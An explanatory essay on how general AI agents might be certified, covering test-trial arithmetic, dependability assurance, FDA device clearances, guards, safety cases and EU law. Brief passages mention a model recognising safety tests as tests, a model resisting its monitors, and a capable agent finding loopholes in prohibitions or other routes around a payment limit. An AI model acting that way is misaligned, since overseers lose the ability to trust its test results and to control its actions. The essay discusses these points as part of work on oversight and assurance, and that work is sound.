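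If a developer extends an email assistant to pay invoices, the theorems don't determine whether it will handle email better or worse. That depends on how much the two tasks have in common and whether the model has enough capacity for both, so the developer would have to test the email task again.

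## How a general agent could be certified

A developer who extends an email agent to pay invoices has to retest one old task, but a developer who extends a general agent has to retest far more. By the 3/p rule, showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts at one task takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Testing 200 tasks separately takes about 600,000 trials. If an expert spends ten minutes judging each result, that is 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of work for one person. Testers have to repeat all of these trials whenever the developer changes the model, unless some of the evidence from the old model still applies.

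| What the tests should show | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| One task fails less than once in 1,000 attempts | 3,000 |
| The average over 200 tasks is below that rate | 3,000 |
| Each of the 200 tasks is below that rate | 600,000 |
| The same, for six versions of the model a year | 3.6 million a year |

The average failure rate is easy to establish, but it can be low even when the agent is very unreliable at one task. If people use an agent equally often for all 200 tasks, it could fail at one of them a fifth of the time, never fail at the others, and still average one failure in 1,000 attempts.

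Testing each task separately avoids this, but even a good agent would struggle to pass. Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 attempts at every task, which is ten times better than required. Its chance of completing 3,000 trials of a task without a failure is about 74%, so it would probably fail the test on about 50 of the 200 tasks. Testers could allow a few failures per task, but they would then need more trials to reach the same confidence.

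### When old evidence still counts

Aircraft makers face a similar problem, because nobody can test a flight system for billions of hours. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that engineers first study the design until they have good reason to believe it contains few or no faults. A feasible amount of testing then adds to that confidence.

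Suppose an assessor thinks a component either has no fault or has one that makes it fail once in 1,000 trials. The component passes 3,000 trials, which a faulty one would do only 5% of the time. If the assessor first thought the two possibilities were equally likely, their confidence that the component has no fault rises to about 95%. If a study of the design had already made them 95% confident, their confidence rises to 99.7%.

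Real faults can be much rarer than one in 1,000, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method that allows for this. In their example, an assessor who is 95% confident in the design and then sees *n* hours without a failure can expect about 10*n* more failure-free hours. An assessor who knows nothing about the design has about an even chance of seeing another *n*.

Engineers can also build up the evidence in stages. Few aircraft of a new type fly in the first year, so it may be enough to have confidence in about 100,000 hours of flight, which takes 10,000 hours of testing. The first year's record then supports confidence in the second year, when more aircraft are flying. This works only if future conditions resemble past ones. The first passengers also accept a higher estimated risk than later ones.

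This method does little for a general agent, because the initial confidence has to come from understanding the design, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for neural networks at present. Retraining may change every parameter in a network. It can also invalidate earlier results, since further training for one purpose sometimes weakens a model's existing protections.

Evidence from earlier tests carries over more easily when the change is outside the model. For example, if a developer adds a calendar tool but the scaffold blocks it during payments, the old payment tests should still apply. But if the agent can consult the calendar before paying, someone has to test payments again.

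Fixing the faults that tests reveal may not help much either. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from the driverless car expert Philip Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults that each cause a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 faults that each cause a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the first system's engineers will have seen practically every fault, while the second's will have seen about 1%. Repairing that 1% would leave the second system almost as unreliable as before. A general agent may well be more like the second system, because it meets so many unusual situations.

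### Approving one use at a time

A regulator can approve a stated use of a system without judging everything the system might do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this with medical devices. A manufacturer states what its device is for, and the FDA can clear it for sale if it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

Some of these devices now contain foundation models. Aidoc, an Israeli company, says its tool for flagging rib fractures was the first device in its regulatory category built on one. In January 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared another Aidoc device, which looks for 11 urgent problems in body scans, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and liver injuries. It flags suspicious scans so that doctors can look at them sooner. It may not be used for diagnosis, and doctors still read every scan.

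Aidoc tested its device separately on each of the 11 findings, using 280 old scans per finding from six US sites, and three senior radiologists determined the right answers. Because some scans served for more than one finding, the company needed 1,769 scans instead of 3,080. Depending on the finding, the device caught between 94% and 99.3% of cases and correctly ruled out the finding in between 95.7% and 99.3% of scans without it. In March the FDA cleared a related device for four more findings, again with 280 scans for each. The amount of testing therefore grew with the number of uses, even though both devices were adapted from a foundation model.

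Publicity for the device included claims that the tests did not cover. Aidoc (2026) called the 11 findings and three cleared earlier a safety net for crowded emergency departments. The trade outlet HLTH (2026) reported about a tenth as many false alerts as with single-condition tools. But the study in the FDA's summary compared the device with an older tool only on speed. The new device took 45 seconds on average to send an alert, against about 11 for the older one. The study did not measure the claimed reduction in false alerts or whether patients received treatment sooner.

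Testing the findings one by one also doesn't show how their errors add up, and a device can be accurate on each finding but noticeably less accurate overall. Each finding has a false alarm rate between 0.7% and 4.3%. If those errors were independent, about 24% of scans with none of the 11 problems would trigger at least one alert. The true figure could be lower, since one confusing scan may cause several false alarms, and hospitals can choose settings that raise fewer alarms but miss more cases.

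Approval by use works for a product whose uses can be listed, but it is much harder to apply to an agent that people buy because they don't yet know what they will ask it to do. The FDA also required only 80% for both kinds of accuracy, which is easier to accept when a doctor reads every scan than when an agent acts alone.

### Surrounding the agent with simpler parts

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting the AI component as little as possible and adding a guard, a simpler component that checks the AI's actions much as Melo and colleagues' judge checks outputs. Engineers can verify the guard by ordinary methods, and their evidence remains valid when the developer replaces the AI model.

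Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a certain block of airspace. An AI system can fly the aircraft in any way within that airspace, while a conventional navigation system tracks its position. If the aircraft is about to leave, a conventional guidance system takes over. They note that an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, endorses this kind of design.

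A guard is only as reliable as the information it uses. The aircraft's guard needs only the aircraft's position, but a guard for a driverless car needs the positions of pedestrians, and detecting them usually takes another neural network. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications would have had the same problem.

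Engineers can give the guard its own sensors and a separately trained network. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody can feasibly confirm that the guard and the system it checks would fail independently, just as nobody can for separately written versions of a program. They suggest changing the job where possible. For instance, an automated shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

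A guard can control a general agent's permissions. Pan and colleagues recommend sending every payment, message and password request through a checkpoint that the agent cannot alter. They would also monitor sequences of actions to catch harm that builds up over several permitted steps. Responses could range from extra logging to pausing for human confirmation to cutting the agent off.

Such a checkpoint can reliably enforce a spending limit but can't judge whether a message is honest. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a model asked to rewrite a text, where a general guard can't tell whether the request comes from someone who wants help with a second language or from a student committing plagiarism. They also warn against relying on protections built into the model, because these share its mistakes about the situation. A guard written for one application can include facts about that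 application, so they want developers of general models to make it easy for others to attach such a guard.

### Certifying the checker

Where a task has a specification, a regulator could certify the program that checks the results instead of the agent. Lean's kernel already does this checking for mathematical proofs. It checks every model's proofs in the same way, so a new model needs no new tests.

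Bloomfield and Rushby suggest extending the idea to other work by having the AI system supply its reasons in a form that a program can check. Pan and colleagues mention a chatbot that gave an Air Canada customer wrong information about bereavement fares. If an airline's chatbot had to submit the fare rule it was using, the customer's travel dates and the steps from those to its answer, a checker could look up the rule, compare the dates with the booking and confirm that the answer follows.

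The airline would first have to write its fare rules precisely enough for a program to apply. The checker would also have to accept some facts that aren't in any database, such as whether the person who died was a close relative. Often the reasons will be too informal for any program to check. A person could review them instead, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a layperson could check the reasoning behind medical advice from an AI system. So this route covers only those of the 200 tasks with a usable definition of a right answer.

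### Arguing a safety case

A safety case can combine evidence from all these routes. It starts with a main claim, such as "this agent will not pay a fraudulent invoice over £1,000", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. One might be that the agent cannot pay without the checkpoint's approval, which engineers can prove. Another might be that staff who review large payments recognise fake invoices, which someone has to test.

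Engineers can keep checking the smaller claims after release. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose safety case includes the claim that it stays at least a metre from pedestrians. If cars often come closer, the engineers learn that something is wrong with the cars or the argument, perhaps before anyone is hurt.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on their most advanced models. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match because new abilities bring new complications.

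OpenAI's training safety guidelines, as 卜 describes them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, cover how the company trains a model to behave well, confines it and monitors it. A colleague who did not help write the safety case writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training. Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

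These checks are useful, but OpenAI's own managers still make the decision, whereas certification requires a body that is responsible to someone besides the developer. In November the company took a step towards outside scrutiny when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published two days later, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

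OpenAI's guidelines also concern whether it is safe to continue training a model. A hospital or bank would need a different argument, about its own use of the finished product. Either argument can be persuasive but rest on weak evidence. For example, a claim that a model won't resist its monitors may depend on tests that the model recognised as tests.

### Examining an agent like a doctor

Society already lets people do open-ended work without specifying everything they should do. A trainee doctor passes examinations that sample medical knowledge, works under supervision, and gradually gets permission to do more alone. A licensing board can later suspend the doctor for bad practice. An agent could go through similar stages. California's driverless cars already do, completing test miles first with a safety driver and then without one.

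Written examinations are probably the weakest part of this plan. They work for people because human abilities tend to be correlated. A candidate who can explain a rare drug interaction almost certainly knows what aspirin is, so a hundred questions can stand in for thousands. Language models don't fit this pattern. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that the models can improve on hard questions and still get easy ones wrong.

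Examinations also don't test for mistakes that human candidates rarely make. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated US bar exam in 2023. Pan and colleagues cite a later report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government. It contained a fabricated court quotation and references to works that don't exist, apparently generated by AI. A bar examiner has little reason to test whether candidates invent quotations, because few lawyers do.

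Supervised work is better evidence, because it tests the agent on the job it will do. An airline could have staff approve each of the agent's refunds at first, then let it issue small ones alone, and raise the limit as its record grows. Aircraft makers also gather evidence in stages. As with other testing, though, even a few hundred refunds without a mistake can't show that failures are very rare.

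A supervisor who sees almost nothing but correct refunds may also stop reading them carefully, so Pan and colleagues would combine supervision with hard limits. They recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and giving the agent no more authority than untrusted software.

A licence would have to apply to one version of an agent with one set of tools. It would also cover every copy of that agent, so while a human doctor's fault affects only that doctor's patients, an agent's fault could affect thousands of hospitals at once. Bloomfield and Rushby object more generally to comparing AI systems with people. We trust a friend because we know how people like us think, but we trust the postal service because rules and organisation constrain it. They argue that AI systems should earn only the kind of trust we place in the postal service, because their fluency makes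 people assume they have a human character that they may lack.

### What aviation guidance and EU law ask for

Aviation regulators have approached machine learning cautiously. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance for systems that assist people or work with them. The agency asks applicants to define the operating domain, show that the training data represent it, and freeze the model before approval. In its roadmap of the same year, the US regulator separates models fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and favours gaining experience with less critical uses first. Neither document offers a way to certify a general agent to fly an airliner. An agent that drafted maintenance summaries for an engineer to check would be a much more likely candidate.

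The EU's AI Act has separate rules for uses and models. It bans a few uses and classes others as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and safety functions in certain products. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust enough for its purpose.

Developers of general-purpose models have different duties, which began to apply in August 2025. They must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and try to reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft or attack.

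An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, July 2026).

| | High-risk use | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| What the law examines | A system for a stated purpose | The model, whatever its later use |
| Main duties | Risk management, records, human oversight, accuracy | Documentation; for the most capable models, risk tests and incident reports |
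| Starting date | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 |

Critics can object that this puts the heavier burden on narrow systems. A small company whose only product ranks job applicants will have to show that it ranks them accurately, while the developer of a general model that can do this and thousands of other tasks does not have to show accuracy on each one. Bloomfield and Rushby make the related engineering point that a general tool should perhaps meet a higher standard because it receives more requests than any single application, although a higher standard is also harder to show.

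A company's duties depend on how it uses a model, so one that turns a general model into a hiring product takes on the same high-risk duties as the small company. The model's developer has separate duties. It would make little sense to ask the developer for an error rate on every possible job, because the dangers depend on where and how people use the model.

This reply answers most of the complaint about unfairness but leaves a practical gap. If a recruiter pastes applications into a general chatbot, the law may treat the recruiter's firm as the provider of a high-risk system. The firm probably won't realise this and will have no test results to show, whereas the small company's narrow product would at least come with evidence.

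### Does high-reliability engineering apply at all?

All five routes assume that someone can describe at least part of what an agent should do. The essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* questions this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means a system that could do a top human expert's work on its own. Its author, a former physicist at an engineering firm, wrote it in response to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called for hundreds of pages of specifications listing required behaviours and acceptable error rates.

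The author's former colleagues built instruments that had to work the first time, including one for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew what each instrument should measure, how precisely and in what conditions, and they understood it well enough to predict its test results numerically. Any mismatch would reveal something they had overlooked. Nobody could write such a specification for an agent that founds and runs a company. In 1994, for example, no one could have specified how Amazon should manage its cloud computing business, because that kind of business didn't exist.

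The author still considers these engineering practices the bare minimum for a powerful autonomous system, and concludes that researchers must find some equivalent, perhaps a specification of the agent's motives instead of its actions. Nobody yet knows how to write or test such a specification.

One reader of the essay objected that AI companies already write long specifications of how their models should respond to requests, such as those for medical advice, and extend them as the models improve. Another suggested making narrow tasks extremely reliable first, for example by making a model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. The author compared this approach to engineering a car for a dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. Success on the track is useful, but it doesn't show how the car will behave on the road.

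A third reader proposed redundancy. If 99.9% of the agents in a data centre behave well, they might catch the few that don't, much as institutions function despite some unreliable employees. This depends on the agents making different mistakes, but Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which copies of the same model tended to fail together.

It might also be enough to specify only the outcomes that must never happen. The essay objects that a capable agent would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, while an agent that reliably followed the spirit of the rules would hardly need a list. This is a serious objection to rules that the agent has to interpret. It has less force against a checkpoint that controls the money, because the agent can't reinterpret a payment limit that a separate program enforces. The agent may still find another way to cause the same harm.

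Pan and colleagues are more optimistic about today's agents. They argue that established reliability engineering is a usable foundation, provided engineers also count unauthorised actions as failures and keep monitoring after release. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, thinks current general-purpose models cannot meet the standard for safety-critical work, which requires accurate results and the same result from the same input. Carchidi recommends that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years into systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, and that it consider a scale for rating the readiness of autonomous systems. Bloomfield and Rushby are less hopeful about such combinations, because explicit rules can also be wrong or incomplete.

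Much of this disagreement arises because the writers have different agents in mind. An airline can list what its refund agent may do, limit each payment and reverse most mistakes, so it can use ordinary reliability engineering. An agent that runs a company for years will face situations nobody listed in advance, and some of its mistakes may be irreversible. Bloomfield and Rushby accept learning from failures for new technology when some failures are tolerable, but not when a single failure could be irreversible.
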